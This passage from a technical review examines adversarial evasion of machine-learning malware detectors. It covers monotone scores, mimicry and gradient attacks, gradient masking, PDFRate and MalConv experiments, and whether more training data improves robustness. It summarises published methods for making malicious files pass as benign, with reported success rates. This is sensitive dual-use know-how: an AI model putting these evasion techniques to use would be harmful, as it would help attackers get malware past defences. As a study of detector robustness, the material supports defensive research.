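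Microsoft adopted a similar arrangement in its Defender antivirus service in late 2018. Its monotone models caught less malware overall than its ordinary ones, but they caught some files that the others missed because of added benign features. According to the company, one of these models protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model caught.

### Which edits the guarantee covers

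A monotone score, which never falls when a feature rises, protects only against edits that cannot lower any feature. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) call a detector robust to a set of edits if no sequence of those edits can change a program's label from malware to benign. They prove that a detector with a monotone score is robust to edits that can never lower a feature.

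They also proved a converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone classifier applied to suitably transformed features. This can be seen by treating the detector's label as a new feature, equal to 1 for malware and 0 for benign. If the detector is robust, no permitted edit can lower this feature, and a classifier that returns it is monotone.

In this sense, monotonicity is sufficient and necessary for robustness to additive modifications. The score may still fall, for example from 3 to 1, as long as it doesn't cross zero. The converse guarantees that suitable features exist for any robust detector, but the proof gives no practical way to find them.

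One way to find them is to combine features. Suppose an adversary can replace a call to one system function with a call to an equivalent one. The count for the first function falls and the count for the second rises, but their sum stays the same, so a monotone detector can safely use the sum. Gimenez and colleagues trained a network to learn such combinations from 1,033 modified programs. They then ran eight automated attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, on 200 malicious programs that the network had detected. The network withstood all eight attacks on 96% of the programs, compared with 82% for an ordinary network.

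A monotone network that used the standard EMBER features without such combinations did worse than the ordinary one, at 71.5%. Some of these features are proportions, such as each character's share of a program's readable text. Adding text made of other characters lowers that share, so a feature's value can fall even when content is only added to the file.

Detectors that use raw bytes have a related problem. Fleshman and colleagues reported that non-negative weights almost eliminated evasion of MalConv by appended content, but later studies evaded the constrained model with the same method. *Mal2GCN* (2021) attributes the failure to the learned byte embeddings, which prevent the network from being monotone even without negative weights. Appended bytes replace padding symbols, and their embedding values can be lower than those of the padding.

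Designers also have to judge correctly which features an adversary can change. Incer and colleagues let their monotone detector treat digital signatures from trusted companies as benign evidence because they assumed malware authors could not obtain them. They trusted only companies that had signed at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in the training set. Microsoft describes attackers who obtained trusted certificates by impersonating registered businesses, and its monotone models ignore certificates.

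A monotone classifier's guarantee doesn't cover removing or disguising malicious features, because its score can fall when a feature disappears. Demontis and colleagues found that the adversary's best strategy also shifted toward removing features against Sec-SVM, which is not monotone. Sec-SVM's bounds allowed larger weights for malicious strings than for benign ones, so an adversary who could both add and remove strings gained more by removing them.

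Removing malicious evidence is harder than adding benign content, but it is possible. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) evaded detectors by both adding and disguising function calls, permissions and web addresses, and checked that the edited apps behaved as before. Packing, which compresses or encrypts a program's code, can hide most static features at once.

Fleshman and colleagues leave packed files to dynamic analysis, because a packed program unpacks itself when it runs. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) applies monotone scores to dynamic analysis too, using logs of a program's behaviour, so that extra harmless activity cannot lower the malware score.

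### Benign evidence with unlimited data

More training data would not make a detector stop using benign evidence. Suppose features occur independently of one another within each class, and let $p_j$ and $q_j$ be the shares of malicious and benign files that contain feature $j$. The logarithm of the odds that a file is malicious is then a linear score with weights

$$w_j = \ln \frac{p_j\,(1-q_j)}{q_j\,(1-p_j)}$$

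A feature found in 2% of malicious files and 10% of benign ones has a weight of −1.69. A larger training set would estimate this weight more accurately, but would not bring it closer to zero. The weight is correct for files drawn from $p(x, y)$, because files with the feature are less likely to be malicious.

A score of 4 corresponds to a 98% probability of malware. Adding three such features to a malicious file with that score lowers the score to −1.08 and the probability to 25%. Only a quarter of ordinary files with the same vector are malicious, so labelling them benign is the best choice. One benign file in 1,000 contains all three features, so the combination does occur in ordinary data. The adversary succeeds by adding the features to files that would otherwise lack them.

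A larger sample helps with the rare strings whose weights depend on one or two malicious apps, and it might make the weights more even. But a monotone detector would have to give the feature in this example a weight of zero or more, so it would make more errors on unmodified files than the best unconstrained classifier, even with unlimited training data.

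## Moving away from known malware or imitating benign files

Adding benign features to a malicious file lowers its score but does not necessarily make it resemble a benign file. The modified file may lie among real benign files in feature space, or in a sparse region where files of either class are rare. It can cross the decision boundary in either case. Moving away from known malware into a sparse region works only where the detector labels that region as benign, but imitating benign files can work even if the detector labels every sparse region as malware.

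The survey *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists gradient-based optimisation and mimicry as separate attack techniques. Biggio and colleagues combined the two in 2013 in a single formula, with one number that sets the weight of imitation.

### One objective with two terms

Their simulated adversary starts from a malicious sample $x^0$ and looks for the $x$ that minimises

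$$F(x) = g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i:\,y_i=-1} \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(x,x_i)}{h}\right) \qquad \text{subject to } d(x,x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

The first term is the detector's score. The second measures how close $x$ is to the $n$ benign samples available to the adversary. Each sample contributes 1 if it is identical to $x$ and less the further away it is, and the bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly the contribution shrinks with distance. Up to a constant factor, the average of these contributions estimates the density of benign samples at $x$, so it is high where benign samples are crowded together and close to zero where there are none.

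The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between lowering the detector's score and moving toward benign samples. With $\lambda = 0$, the search only lowers the score, even in regions where no real files occur, which tests whether this is enough to evade the detector. A large $\lambda$ moves the search toward regions with many benign samples even if the score does not fall on the way, which tests imitation. Imitation usually takes more changes because the path is less direct.

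A small example shows why both settings are needed. Suppose a detector uses one keyword count and has one malicious training file with a count of 0 and one benign file with a count of 20:

$$g(x) = e^{-0.25x^2} - e^{-0.25(x-20)^2} + b$$

The adversary can only add keywords. The last two columns use $h = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$.

| Keyword count | Score with $b=-0.1$ | Score with $b=+0.1$ | Benign density | Objective $F$ with $b=+0.1$ |
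|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (malicious training file) | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| 4 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| 10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | −0.27 |
| 17 | −0.21 | −0.01 | 0.74 | −0.75 |
| 20 (benign training file) | −1.10 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −1.90 |

With $b=-0.1$, the modified file evades the detector after four additions, while still far from the benign one. With $b=+0.1$, the score levels off at 0.10, and a search that follows only the score stops there with the file still classified as malware. The objective in the last column keeps falling, so a search that uses it continues to a count of 17, where the score turns negative. The label depends only on the sign of the score, so a negative $F$ does not mean the file has evaded the detector.

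Biggio and colleagues illustrated the difference with images of handwritten digits. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on 100 images of 3s and 7s, treating the 3s as malware. The search could change an image's total grey level by up to 5,000, the same as turning about 20 of its 784 pixels from black to white. With $\lambda = 0$, the SVM soon classified a modified 3 as a 7, although the image looked only faintly like a 7. With $\lambda = 10$, the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

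A classifier can label an image a 7 because the image has enough features that count as evidence for a 7, even if it doesn't resemble any real 7. In the same way, a classifier can label a malicious file benign even if the file doesn't resemble any benign file.

### The PDF experiment of 2013

Biggio and colleagues then applied the method to 500 malicious PDF documents from a public collection and 500 benign ones from the web. They split the documents at random into 500 for training and 500 for testing, and repeated this five times. The features were about 100 keyword counts. The adversary could add up to 50 keywords to a document but could not remove any. For each detector, they set the threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.5% and measured how the false negative rate rose as the adversary was allowed to add more keywords.

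With $\lambda = 0$ and full knowledge of the detector, the search almost always evaded the linear SVMs after 5 to 10 additions, regardless of regularisation strength. A linear score has the same slope everywhere, so the search kept raising the keyword count with the most negative weight until that count reached the cap of 100, then moved to the next. For most documents, ten additions would therefore be ten more occurrences of one keyword, which count as benign evidence but don't make the document look like a typical benign one. Adding the density term made the attack on linear SVMs less successful at a given budget because it diverted the search from the most direct path.

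The density term could help the adversary evade SVMs with the exponential kernel, which were harder to evade than linear ones. In one configuration, the search with $\lambda = 500$ succeeded significantly more often than the search on the score alone. This is likely because, as in the example with $b=+0.1$, the score levelled off above zero for some documents and the density term kept moving them towards benign ones.

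Without the density term ($\lambda = 0$), the neural networks seemed much more robust than either kind of SVM, and they still detected most malicious documents even at large budgets. When Biggio and colleagues added the term, the search evaded the networks far more often.

In the neural network experiments, a weight of 500 on the density term made the search almost entirely imitate benign documents. The density estimate used the 50 nearest benign documents and a bandwidth of 10. If each of those documents differs from the malicious one by 30 keywords, each contributes $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, and the weighted density term is about 25. Adding one keyword that brings the document closer to all 50 lowers the objective by about 2.6, while the network's score lies between 0 and 1 and so can never fall by more than 1.

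The experiment does not show how many evasions came from moving away from known malware and how many came from imitating benign files. Biggio and colleagues counted missed documents but did not report how close each one ended up to benign documents. A search with $\lambda = 0$ can still reach a region full of benign files, and a search with a large $\lambda$ still lowers the score when it can. The rule against removing keywords also limits imitation, because the adversary cannot lower the count of a keyword that appears more often in the malicious document than in benign ones.

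### Why the search failed on neural networks

The networks applied the function $\sigma$ to their final sum, which Biggio and colleagues call $h(x)$. To avoid confusion with the bandwidth, let $u$ be that sum, so that $g = \sigma(u)$, and let $s_k$ be the output of hidden unit $k$. The slope of the score with respect to feature $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_j} = g(x)\,\big(1-g(x)\big)\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\, s_k\,(1-s_k)\, v_{kj}$$

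The factor in front of the sum is close to zero when the network is confident. If $u = 12$, the score is 0.999994 and the factor is about 0.000006. An addition that lowers $u$ by 1 lowers the score by only about 0.00001. Because the search stops when a step barely improves the objective, it stops almost immediately, even though 13 such additions would lower $u$ to −1 and evade the detector.

Biggio and colleagues attributed the networks' apparent robustness to a score that was essentially flat far from the boundary. For many malicious documents, the search could not begin. The density term still had a slope there, which gave the search a direction.

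Changing $\lambda$ did not change the detector or the set of permitted documents, so any document that evaded a network in the imitation experiment was also available to the adversary in the earlier experiment. The low false negative rate at $\lambda = 0$ was therefore the result of a weak search and provided little information about where the boundary lay.

An adversary who knows the network can easily avoid some flatness by lowering $u$ instead of $g$, since a lower $u$ always means a lower $g$. This does not help if the hidden units are also flat because their outputs are close to 0 or 1. It also does not help against a kernel detector when the adversary's sample is far from all the training samples, because the score there is close to $b$ in every direction. In that case, the adversary needs some other guide, such as the positions of benign files.

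### Misleading gradients in later work

Researchers now call this problem gradient masking. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), a defence masks its gradients if the local slope is usually not a useful guide to the nearest adversarial examples. Gradient masking is one of the most common reasons a defence appears to work at first and later fails.

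Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Seven of them relied on making gradients unusable. Attacks adapted to each of those seven broke six completely and one partially.

They also listed signs that an attack has failed for this reason. For example, an attack that ignores gradients may do better than one that uses them, or random sampling may find adversarial examples that the gradient search missed. Passing such checks does not prove that a defence is robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence that passes all five of the usual checks although its robustness comes mainly from obfuscated gradients.

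One of the five checks needs care with malware. Athalye and colleagues reason that an attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, so a success rate below 100% suggests a poor attack. That holds for images, where the adversary can change any pixel and turn one picture into another. But an adversary who can only add features cannot reach every feature vector. Even unlimited additions fail against a monotone detector, and this failure reflects the detector's robustness to additions rather than a poor attack.

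Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, developed automatic tests for six ways in which gradient-based attacks fail, including getting stuck in flat regions. They reran published evaluations and repaired the attacks. One defence, defensive distillation, trains a network so that its last step saturates, as $\sigma$ does in the example above. In the original type of evaluation, the network classified 95% of attacked digit images correctly. When they computed the slope from the values before that last step, it classified only 1% correctly.

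Deep neural rejection bears more directly on the problem of unsupported regions. It uses SVMs with the exponential kernel to add a class for suspicious inputs to an image classifier. For inputs unlike the training data, these SVMs give low scores that are nearly the same for every class. The defence handled 75% of images correctly under the original attack, which sometimes got stuck in the rejection class. An attack that ran for longer and steered away from that class reduced this to 3%. The defence rejected unfamiliar inputs, but many adversarial examples remained in regions it accepted.

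Pintor and colleagues also checked attacks on two malware detectors. After an attack on MalConv, the network still detected 26 of 100 malicious Windows programs. The final $\sigma$ hampered this attack too. For 12 of the programs, the attack found a version that evaded detection but returned a later one that did not. Counting those as evasions would reduce the detection rate to 14%. They found no such faults in the attack on Drebin, whose linear score has a constant slope. Drebin's detection rate was 58% after five additions and zero after 25.

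A detector can add a density check to try to catch samples unlike its training data. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested an Android detector that combines a neural network with a density estimate, which marks an app as suspicious if the values in the network's last hidden layer are unusual. Their attack had to lower the malware score while keeping the app below the threshold for suspicion. It succeeded on more than 90% of malicious apps with fewer than ten feature changes, and on all of them with 20. The result does not rule out density checks in general, because this one measured density in the hidden layer rather than in the original feature space. An app with a very rare combination of features can still produce ordinary hidden-layer values.

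In the same study, imitation, which used no gradients, was the only attack that did not evade the undefended network every time. This fits the earlier result for linear SVMs, where copying benign files was unnecessary because the score already indicated how to modify a sample to evade detection.

### Imitation against PDFRate

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov tested both approaches on PDFRate, a research system that anyone could use online. PDFRate is a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and its score is the percentage of trees that vote for malware. It uses 202 features of a document's structure and metadata. The simulated adversary knew 135 of them and could change 68, 33 of which it could only increase.

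Šrndić and Laskov started with 100 malicious documents from PDFRate's own training set, which should have made evasion harder. PDFRate gave all but three a score of 100%. They inserted content that PDF readers ignore but that affects PDFRate's features, and used a separate analysis service to check that the modified documents were still malicious. The results therefore concern working files, unlike those of many feature-space experiments.

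The imitation attack gave a malicious document the feature values of a benign one, as far as the permitted changes allowed. It tried 30 benign documents for each malicious one and kept the version that best evaded a local classifier. The other attack used Biggio and colleagues' objective, with both its score and density terms. Decision trees have no usable slope, so the adversary followed the slope of a surrogate classifier's score instead.

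An adversary who knew only the features could reduce the median score from nearly 100% to about 33%. One who also knew the training data and the type of classifier could reduce it to about 28%. Depending on how much the adversary knew, the median was 28–42% for imitation and 29–34% for the combined objective. PDFRate's developers had published no threshold, but at a threshold of 50%, at least three quarters of the modified documents would have passed as benign in every attack except imitation by the adversary who knew the least.

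The search guided by the combined objective sometimes produced feature values that no real document could have. In one example, the file size and version number were both negative, so the density term had not kept the search entirely within the range of real files. Šrndić and Laskov's software rejected such values when it built the document, and side effects changed other features too.

Plain imitation did about as well as the more elaborate search, which suggests that much of the fall in scores comes from features that look benign. Šrndić and Laskov blame PDFRate's choice of features. These are easily computed side effects that tend to accompany malware, and an adversary can change many of them without touching the malicious content.

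The modified documents had a median score of 33%, meaning that about a third of the trees still voted for malware. In *When a Tree Falls*, PDFRate's developers, Smutz and Stavrou (2016), used such split votes by changing the detector to return "uncertain" when too many trees disagree. The trees agreed strongly on the vast majority of more than 100,000 documents from a real network. The detector returned "uncertain" for most evasion attempts, including nine imitation scenarios from two studies.

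This suggests that many of the imitations did not reach the regions where benign documents are common. The adversary cannot directly control 134 of the 202 features, so a modified document combines benign values for some features with malicious values for others. Few training documents have such a mixture, so an imitation that relies on benign evidence can still end up in a region with little training data. Split votes are only indirect evidence of this, because trees also disagree in regions with many training samples where benign and malicious files overlap.

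In some of the nine scenarios, the adversary did the opposite, starting with a benign document and adding malicious content while changing the structure as little as possible. The document starts among the benign files in feature space, so it does not have to cross an unsupported region to get there. A detector that labels every unsupported region as malware could still miss the document if the added content barely changes its features.

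## Would a larger training set remove the errors?

If a detector misses modified malware because it learned from too few files, training it on more files should shrink the difference between its adversarial risk and its ordinary false negative rate. Detectors trained on different files should also make different errors, since each one's errors would depend on the peculiarities of its own sample. Both predictions hold in some cases and fail in others, and the failures suggest causes that more data would not remove.

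### Samples needed for ordinary and for robust accuracy

Even in a very simple setting, a classifier can need far more samples to withstand an adversary than to do well on unmodified data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for data of the form

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z$$

The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The learner does not know the vector $\theta$, which has length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features. The noise $z$ is drawn independently for each feature from a normal distribution with variance 1. The adversary may change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$, and the robust error is the adversarial risk counted over both classes.

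If $\sigma$ is at most a certain constant times $d^{1/4}$, a single training sample is enough, with high probability, for an ordinary error of at most 1%. A robust error of at most 1% takes more. At the highest noise level the theorem allows, and for $\varepsilon$ up to one quarter but not very close to zero, the necessary number of samples $n$ satisfies

$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

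where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. With fewer samples than the lower limit, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half, which is no better than giving every sample the same label.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, each of which averages +1 in malicious files and −1 in benign ones, with standard deviation $\sigma = 5$. A classifier trained on one malicious file uses that file's features as its weights, so each weight is 1 plus a random error of about 5, and 42% of the weights have the wrong sign. Still, a new malicious file scores about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,550. Only about one in 20,000 scores below zero and is misclassified as benign. The errors in the weights are unrelated to the noise in the new file, so their effects mostly cancel when the score is summed over the features.

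An adversary can make those errors add up by moving every feature against the sign of its weight. If the adversary can change each feature by 0.25, the score falls by a quarter of the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is about 10,200. Averaging over more training files makes the weights more accurate and weakens the attack.

| Training files | Typical error in each weight | Fall in score under attack | Malicious files missed under attack |
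|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 10,200 | 53% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 7,300 | 7% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 6,100 | 0.5% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2,500 | practically none |

The numbers in the example are small because it has few features for its noise level. With a million features and $\sigma = 15.8$, training on one file still gives about the same ordinary error, but a classifier trained on ten files is about as vulnerable as the classifier in the first row. A hundred times as many features therefore requires ten times as many files, as the $\sqrt{d}$ in the theorem implies.

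In this example the finite sample causes all of the vulnerability. The theorem does not apply directly to malware, because it assumes an adversary who changes every feature slightly, while someone who adds strings to an app changes a few features completely. Schmidt and colleagues also studied features that are always +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more samples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 needs only one sample, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. Rounding would not help a malware detector whose adversary turns a 0 into a 1.

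The theorem also concerns what can be learned from the samples, which ordinary training may not achieve. In the example, the best classifier for unmodified files is also robust, so learning it more accurately solves the problem. This doesn't work for a detector that lowers the score for benign content, because the best classifier for unmodified files is then easy to evade.

Experiments on images show a similar need for data. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of several image collections, including one with more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers. They used adversarial training, which trains on samples modified to raise the loss. On the house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network learned to classify attacked training images correctly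 but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, a gap of about 50 percentage points.

That 47% was among the best published results in 2018. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites later work on the same photographs, in which robustness grew with larger networks and large amounts of synthetic training data until it levelled off near 90%. People also misclassify some of the attacked images that those networks still get wrong. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) surveyed 77 papers in *It Is All About Data* and likewise concluded that robust models need more samples, especially when there are many features. They warn that most of the papers ran experiments only on images, so the findings may not apply elsewhere.

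### When more data makes robustness more costly

Robust classifiers often do worse than ordinary ones on unmodified data, and a larger training set can increase this difference. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved this in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* for a linear classifier whose weights have a maximum size. They compared ordinary training with training against an adversary who can change each feature by $\varepsilon$, and measured both classifiers' loss on unmodified test data.

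Suppose one feature averages $\mu$ in malicious files and $-\mu$ in benign ones. Ordinary training gives it the largest permitted weight, with whichever sign fits the training files. Adversarial training does the same only if the difference between the classes in the training files is too large for the adversary to reverse by changing the feature by up to $\varepsilon$ in each file. Otherwise, it sets the weight to zero.

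If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\mu$, more data makes ordinary training more certain to use the feature and robust training more certain to ignore it. The difference in loss then grows with every added sample and never closes. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\mu$, both classifiers eventually use the feature and the difference shrinks to zero, but it can grow for a long time first. Chen and colleagues prove that it is still growing when

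$$n < 2\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon/\mu}\right)\left(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the feature within each class. For an adversary with $\varepsilon = 0.9\mu$ and a noisy feature with $\sigma = 100\mu$, that is about 46,000 samples.

These results are compatible with those of Schmidt and colleagues, who counted errors under attack. More data can reduce the errors that an adversary causes while increasing the accuracy that a classifier loses on unmodified files by being robust. Monotone malware detectors also lose accuracy on unmodified files when they ignore evidence that a file is benign.

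### One malware detector, three training sets

Suciu and colleagues ran the most direct test on malware, comparing three versions of the raw-byte network MalConv, each trained on a different dataset. The smallest training set had 8,598 programs, 4,598 of them malicious. The next was EMBER, a public dataset with 900,000 training programs, for which a trained MalConv was already available. The largest had 12.5 million programs from VirusTotal and the companies ReversingLabs and FireEye, 2.2 million of them malicious. They drew the smallest set from the same collection as the largest, and all the test programs were newer than the training programs.

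More data improved ordinary accuracy. The network trained on 12.5 million programs correctly classified 89% of the 3.8 million test programs from the large collection, compared with 73% for the network trained on 8,598 programs.

For each network, Suciu and colleagues took 400 malicious programs that the network detected and added bytes to the end of each, where they do not affect what the program does. They chose the bytes at random, copied them from the beginnings of benign programs, or selected them using the gradient of the network's loss. No program with random bytes added evaded detection. The table gives the share of programs that evaded detection with the other two methods.

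| Method and number of added bytes | 8,598 training programs | 900,000 | 12.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied benign bytes, 500 | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Copied benign bytes, 2,000 | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Copied benign bytes, 5,000 | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Copied benign bytes, 10,000 | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| Gradient-chosen bytes, 500 | 1% | 13% | 13% |
| Gradient-chosen bytes, 2,000 | 2% | 18% | 30% |
| Gradient-chosen bytes, 5,000 | 2% | 26% | 52% |
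| Gradient-chosen bytes, 10,000 | 1% | 33% | 71% |

The results for copied bytes fit the finite-sample explanation. Suciu and colleagues attribute them to severe overfitting, because the small training set had too few programs for a network of MalConv's capacity. Particular byte sequences from benign programs could change the output of the network trained on that set, but had almost no effect on the networks trained on more data.

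The gradient-chosen bytes show the opposite trend. Suciu and colleagues suggest that a network trained on more data learns more about byte sequences, so its gradient is more useful for changing many bytes together. The small network's gradient gave too little information for this.

Suciu and colleagues attribute the result to the attack's search method as well as to the detector. The attack computed the gradient once, at the random bytes it started from, and then changed all the added bytes in a single step. They expect an attack that recomputes the gradient after each change to succeed more often. The 1% success rate against the small network may therefore be far below its true adversarial risk, just as a flat score once made neural networks for PDF files look robust. They also tried an earlier study's attack, which takes repeated gradient steps, but it evaded none of the networks, and some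 bytes kept cycling through the same values. The experiment therefore cannot show which of the three networks is the most vulnerable.

Training on 12.5 million programs did not make MalConv robust. At least 71% of the malicious programs tested still had a modified version that it missed. Suciu and colleagues attribute part of this to the network's design. Each filter keeps only its strongest response, wherever in the file it occurs, so the network has no information about position. Ten thousand added bytes fill only about 20 of the 4,195 windows the network can read, but if those windows produce the strongest responses, they replace the evidence from the original program. Training on more files changes what the filters respond to but not the design.

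Gradient-guided changes to unused gaps inside a program, with nothing added at the end, gave similar results. They evaded the EMBER network in up to 15% of cases and the network trained on 12.5 million programs in up to 28%. The EMBER network's gradients for those bytes were very small, so the attack changed an average of only 291 bytes per program, compared with 1,117 for the other network.

The training sets differed in more than size. About 53% of the programs in the smallest set were malicious, compared with 18% in the largest, and EMBER came from a different source. The success rates were also not measured at the same false positive rate. These differences could explain some of the variation between the networks, but probably not a rise from 1% to 71%.

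### Later evidence on the amount of data

Later comparisons of malware detectors have also changed several things at once. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) describes about 78,000 malicious Windows programs modified with five automated tools. Against a detector trained on the 2018 version of EMBER, it reports evasion rates of 98.35% and 92.20% for its two collections. The detector for EMBER2024, which has more and newer training files, was hard to evade.

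More data may have contributed to that improvement, but EMBER2024 also describes each program with additional features, such as properties of its digital signature and warnings about errors in its structure. Some of these could reveal automated edits directly. The older detector was also a poor match for the programs in the study, recognising only 42.1% of the unmodified malware in one collection and 73.4% in the other.

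Image classifiers provide a wider range of training set sizes. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 of them, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, with attacks that included coloured masks, added objects and changes of style. Attack success fell with the logarithm of the number of training images $N$:

$$\text{success rate (\%)} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} N$$

Each tenfold increase in training data is therefore associated with a success rate about 3 percentage points lower. Across the whole range, the fitted rate falls from about 36% to 23% as the number of images grows 18,000-fold. Even this may overstate the effect of data, because models trained on more data also tended to be larger, and larger models did better.

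The choice of images mattered too. The most robust model, a DINOv2 model, was trained on a carefully selected collection, and attacks on it succeeded 10.3% of the time. Models trained on about 155 times as many images were slightly less robust. The attacks in this study did not use any model's gradients or scores, so an adversary who searched for each model's weaknesses would probably succeed more often.

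### Attacks that carry over to other detectors

An attack that exploits the peculiarities of one training sample should fail against a detector trained on another. Only the part of an attack that exploits real differences between the classes transfers. In the example with 10,000 features, suppose two classifiers each learn from a different malicious file. An attack fitted to the first lowers its score by about 10,200 but lowers the second's by only about 400, because the errors in their weights are unrelated. If both classifiers learn from unlimited data, an attack fitted the same way to either one lowers both scores by 2,500.

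Biggio and colleagues found that attacks on PDF detectors transferred well from a surrogate classifier to the detector. Their adversary could not inspect the detector, so it trained the surrogate on 100 other documents, a fifth as many as were used to train the detector. When the search used only the classifier's score, attacks developed on the surrogate evaded the detector almost as often as attacks developed with full knowledge of it.

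The adversary had labelled the 100 documents with the detector's output, but surrogates trained on the true labels gave similar results, since the detector was right about nearly all the documents. The attack therefore probably did not depend on the surrogate copying the detector's mistakes. For linear detectors, the attack also began with the same keyword in most cases. Separate samples had led to the same weakness, as one would expect if the keyword really is more common in benign documents. However, all the documents came from the same two collections, so the weakness might be peculiar to those collections.

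Suciu and colleagues found that modified programs that evaded one of their raw-byte networks almost never evaded another. One network was trained on EMBER and the other on 12.5 million programs, and at most 2 of 400 modified programs transferred in either direction. This fits the prediction that errors depend on the training sample, but the weak single-step attack could also explain it. Stronger attacks might exploit features that both networks use.

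Košťál and Jureček describe a similar drop for AMG, a tool that learns which edits evade a particular detector. It evaded an EMBER detector in 53.84% of cases, MalConv in 11.41%, and commercial antivirus products in 2.31% on average. These detectors differ in their features and design as well as their training files, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of the training set alone.

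Some edits work even when the attacker knows nothing about the particular detector. In an earlier study that Košťál and Jureček summarise, a median of 54 out of 65 antivirus products detected the original malware. The median fell to 26 after edits chosen by a trained program and to 16 after random edits. Packing, which hides most static features, was the most consistently effective edit. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found that attacks developed on a public model also worked on a production email scanner with the same weights, but that attacks transferred less often between separately trained models.

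*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) identifies the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity as the main factors in how well an attack transfers. If the surrogate fits its own training files too closely, the adversary can end up exploiting errors that the target does not make.

Training an attacker's surrogate model on more data does not reliably prevent overfitting. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) reports tests of surrogates trained on different shares of the original training data. On Drebin's data, the average evasion rate fell as the share rose from 25% to 75%, then increased when the surrogates had all of it. On a second malware dataset, the attack worked best with 25%, and the paper presents this as a sign of overfitting. Surrogates trained on the target's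 outputs worked better than those trained on its data, probably because they imitated its behaviour more closely.

### Features that predict well but are easy to change

A rival explanation of transfer does not depend on the training set being finite. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers are vulnerable because they rely on features that predict the label but that an adversary can easily change. Two models trained on different samples from the same distribution tend to learn the same features, so an attack on one often works on the other.

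A feature here is any function $f$ of the input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the adversary has made the worst permitted change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Ordinary training favors useful features, whether or not they are robust. Suppose a measurement averages +0.1 in malicious files and −0.1 in benign ones, with a standard deviation of 0.03. This measurement alone classifies 99.96% of files correctly, but an adversary who can change it by 0.25 can make nearly every malicious file look benign. A larger sample would only confirm that the measurement is an excellent predictor, so the classifier would still rely on it.

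Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training networks on images that looked mislabelled. They chose a random new class for each photograph they took from CIFAR-10, then changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary network assigned the photograph to that class. An image labelled "cat" might still look like a dog. They then trained a new network on these images and labels, and tested it on unmodified photographs with their true labels.

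The new network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the originals and 10% for guessing. It could hardly have learned to do this from the visible content of the training images, which was unrelated to their labels. The small changes must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of cats, because changes that exploited only the first network's accidental errors would not have helped the new network recognize real cats.

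In a harder version, the old class determined the new one, so that every dog, for example, was relabeled as a cat. A network that relied on visible content would get the test photographs wrong, but the trained network still classified 43.7% of them correctly. On a set of larger photographs, accuracy was 87.9% in the first version and 64.4% in the harder one.

Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on images modified to fool one particular network. That network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images. This is the result to expect if adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks use the same features.

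An adversary who can only add strings can lower a malware detector's score by adding benign ones, so those strings are non-robust features. Malicious strings are robust evidence because the adversary cannot remove them.

Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that these features explain every adversarial example. They mention work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit such features. A new network trained on those examples cannot learn to classify ordinary images.

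### Errors peculiar to one network

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, developed a way to tell the two kinds of adversarial example apart. They call an example an adversarial bug if it exploits a blind spot of one trained network without adding or removing features that predict the label. A bug should have little effect on other networks.

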